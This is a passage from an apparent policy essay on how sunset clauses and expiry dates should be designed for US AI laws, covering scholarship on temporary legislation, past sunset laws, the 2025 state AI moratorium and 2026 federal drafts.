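Gersen explains how this can distort the evidence for renewal. Companies respond too little to a costly temporary duty, so the duty looks less effective than a permanent one would be. They respond too much to a temporary benefit because they rush to use it before it ends. Legislators may then drop a duty they should keep and renew a benefit they should end. Gersen concludes that temporary laws produce better information when it comes from outside sources, such as scientific research. Legislators reviewing a duty to test AI models would therefore learn more from independent research on the models than from counting how many companies comply.

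According to *After the sunset*, temporary laws can keep affecting behaviour after they expire and are no longer enforced. A company that has trained staff to report safety incidents might keep reporting them, but it is less likely to keep delaying profitable releases once the law no longer requires it.

In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) argues that the threat of expiry also lets members of Congress extract more from interest groups that want renewal. She adds that temporary laws make planning harder, and that legislators are unlikely to know how long a law should last. Her main evidence comes from tax law, where the number of provisions with an end date rose from fewer than two dozen in the early 1990s to more than a hundred about ten years later. Many had end dates because a temporary tax cut looks cheaper than a permanent one under budget rules.

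Kysar recommends a presumption against temporary laws, though a weaker one for emergencies and experiments. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, reply that her argument is compelling for tax but doesn't apply so broadly. Rules on AI don't usually involve the budget tricks she describes, and many are experimental. But the lobbying problem also applies to AI, since a large AI company can afford to fight every renewal and a small safety group may not be able to.

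### What happened to earlier sunset laws

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and about half the US states adopted some version. The laws were meant to close agencies and end regulations that were no longer needed. They soon fell out of favour because reviews took a lot of work and seemed to achieve little. Gersen quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who wrote in 1982 that the laws had abolished only trivial regulations, which legislators would probably have repealed anyway. However, researchers found that Tennessee's law had led legislators to review agencies more.

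A 2025 study by Jones and Quandt is more favourable. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt's summary of it, reports the most consistent gains from sunsets on agencies, though these vary considerably between states. Sunsets on individual rules helped only if legislators examined the rules seriously and the rules actually expired unless legislators voted to keep them. Otherwise the dates became "symbolic deadlines". These are associations, and states that take sunset reviews seriously may also be better governed in other ways.

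Congress lets some laws expire and renews others. It let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons expire in 2004, and it let the independent counsel law lapse after renewing it several times. But it extended a tax credit for hiring despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no effect on employers. About half the powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, were due to end in 2005. Congress extended the deadline by three months, then renewed most of them after an intense debate. An expiry date can force a serious debate, but it doesn't guarantee one or make legislators follow the evidence.

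The closest precedent for a temporary ban on state AI laws is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states from taxing internet access for three years. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, present it as a successful example of Congress leaving a new industry free to develop. Congress kept renewing the ban, however, and made it permanent in 2016.

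Commercial spaceflight has a similar history. A 2004 law stopped federal regulators from writing rules for the safety of people on board private spacecraft unless a serious incident occurred. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* recommends this approach for AI and says the ban ran until 2023. But Congress originally set the ban to end in 2012 and has extended it repeatedly, most recently in 2024, to 2028. The extensions may have been sensible, since the industry took longer to develop than Congress expected. Still, anyone who supports a limit on regulation because it is temporary should allow for the chance that it will keep being extended.

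### How long should a limit on AI laws last?

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws specifically about AI. As Frazier and Thierer explain, states could still have enforced laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like any comparable system. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, negotiators shortened the moratorium to five years in a compromise, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

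The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June 2026, proposed a narrower limit. It would have overridden only state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and the override would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)). States could still have regulated how people use AI.

The table shows how many times AI's time horizon would double over each period, with the total growth in brackets.

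| Proposed limit | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years (draft of 2026) | 10 (about 1,000×) | 5.1 (35×) | 2.1 (4.3×) |
| 5 years (compromise of 2025) | 16.7 (about 100,000×) | 8.6 (380×) | 3.5 (12×) |
| 10 years (House bill of 2025) | 33.3 (about 10 billion×) | 17.1 (about 145,000×) | 7.1 (130×) |

The largest numbers are not realistic forecasts. Growth of 10 billion times from a horizon of 40 hours would mean tasks that take a person over 200 million years of work. The trend would surely break, or the measure would stop making sense, long before then. But even at the slowest pace in the table, the horizon would pass two and a half years of work within the ten years. Legislators who voted for the moratorium in 2025 would have been deciding what states could do about AI systems that nobody could yet describe.

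If a limit remains suitable for three doublings, it should end after 11 months at the fastest pace, 21 months at the middle pace and 51 months at the slowest. Three years is too long at the two faster paces and too short at the slowest. States would also need time to write new laws after the limit ended.

There are good reasons for a limit on regulation to expire sooner than a safety duty. When a safety duty lapses, companies can stop complying the same day. When a limit lapses, states regain the power to regulate but don't have to use it, so an early end usually does less immediate harm, which makes A smaller in the earlier formula. A limit also prevents states from trying out rules, so Congress has less evidence when it decides whether to renew the limit, whereas a duty to report incidents adds to the evidence.

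Supporters of a longer moratorium say differing state laws burden companies, especially small ones. Frazier and Thierer count more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states. They note that a moratorium would leave existing consumer and civil rights laws in force and wouldn't stop Congress from passing its own rules. A very short moratorium would do little for these companies, because a developer planning three years ahead would still have to prepare for the state laws.

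That argument is stronger if federal rules replace the state laws. The 2025 moratorium contained no replacement, so many AI-specific protections could have been missing for a decade if Congress had failed to agree on one. The 2026 draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire independent auditors. A Senate draft from September 2026 goes further in some respects. It would override state AI laws but also give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

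Not everyone supports replacing state laws with federal duties. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn a floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". If federal rules fall behind, states can't add to them until the override ends. An override should therefore expire before the federal duties do. Companies would then face both federal and state rules, which would give them a reason to help Congress agree on a better national standard.

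Congress could also copy the spaceflight law's exception for serious incidents. A limit on state AI laws might last three years but end early if an AI system caused a defined level of harm, or if models passed a capability trigger. Congress should specify whether suspended state laws would then come back into force automatically. If they don't, each state might need months to pass its law again.

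### How to design an expiry date

Legislators can let one part of a law expire and keep the rest. In a frontier AI law, the compute threshold goes out of date much faster than the duty to report accidents. The threshold could reasonably expire after two years, while the duty could last much longer or have no end date.

The law needs a fallback in case a threshold expires and nothing replaces it, because otherwise nobody would know which models the duty covers. If the law is aimed at the frontier, the duty could apply to any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If the law is aimed at a fixed dangerous ability, it would be better to keep the old threshold until a regulator replaces it.

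For a whole duty, several fallbacks are possible:

- The duty ends. This puts the most pressure on its supporters, but a deadlock leaves people unprotected.
- The duty continues for one fixed extension, such as 12 months, and then ends. This allows for a delay in the legislature but not for a long deadlock.
- A regulator's revised version takes effect unless the legislature rejects it. This keeps the duty up to date, but gives more power to officials whom nobody elected.
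- The duty continues indefinitely. The end date then works like a review date, as with the European Commission's self-renewing power to change the AI Act's compute threshold.

The second and third options are the most promising for safety duties, because neither ends protection the first time the legislature misses a deadline. Simple expiry is better for a limit on state laws, because once the limit expires, the states can act even if Congress doesn't.

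Legislators can also guarantee themselves a vote. Gersen describes a bill, introduced by Senator Edward Kennedy in 1979, that would have required the president to send Congress recommendations on related groups of agencies. If the responsible committees did nothing within a year, the proposals would have gone automatically to the floor of each house. Congress never passed the bill, but a similar rule could keep a few people from blocking a renewal by never scheduling a vote on it. A majority could still vote down a useful rule, but it would have to do so openly.

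Frazier recommends setting the criteria for renewal in advance and asking independent researchers, such as the AI centres at law schools, to judge whether a law has met them. Their report should assess whether the rule reduced the harm it targeted, what compliance cost and how the technology has changed. If renewing a law takes a year, lawmakers need the report on a law that expires after two years after only 12 months, when companies may barely have started to comply. Safety duties therefore usually need longer terms than thresholds, which officials can check against new data at any time.

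Officials who dislike a rule shouldn't be able to end it by failing to publish the report. A safety duty could therefore stay in force until the report is published. A limit on state laws could instead expire if there is no report, since those who want to keep states from acting should have to show that the limit is working. In both cases, the law has to fund the researchers and give them access to the companies' data.

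Even a published report may change nothing. Frazier says that nine federal agencies examined more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 but made very few changes. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that the agencies revised, clarified or removed text 90% of the time. Such reviews can therefore have very different results under different administrations, which is a reason to require a vote as well as a report.

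Finally, legislators can stagger the expiry dates of a law's parts. Kysar notes that 69 federal tax provisions were due to expire in 2010 alone. If an entire AI law ended on one day, a small group could threaten to let all of it lapse to weaken a single part. With separate dates, a deadlock over the threshold would leave incident reporting and whistleblower protection in force. But companies and safety groups would have to lobby more often, which favours whoever has more money. Legislators can limit that burden by setting end dates only for the parts most likely to become outdated, and by giving the same date to parts that depend on each other, such as a testing duty and the standard that defines an adequate test.
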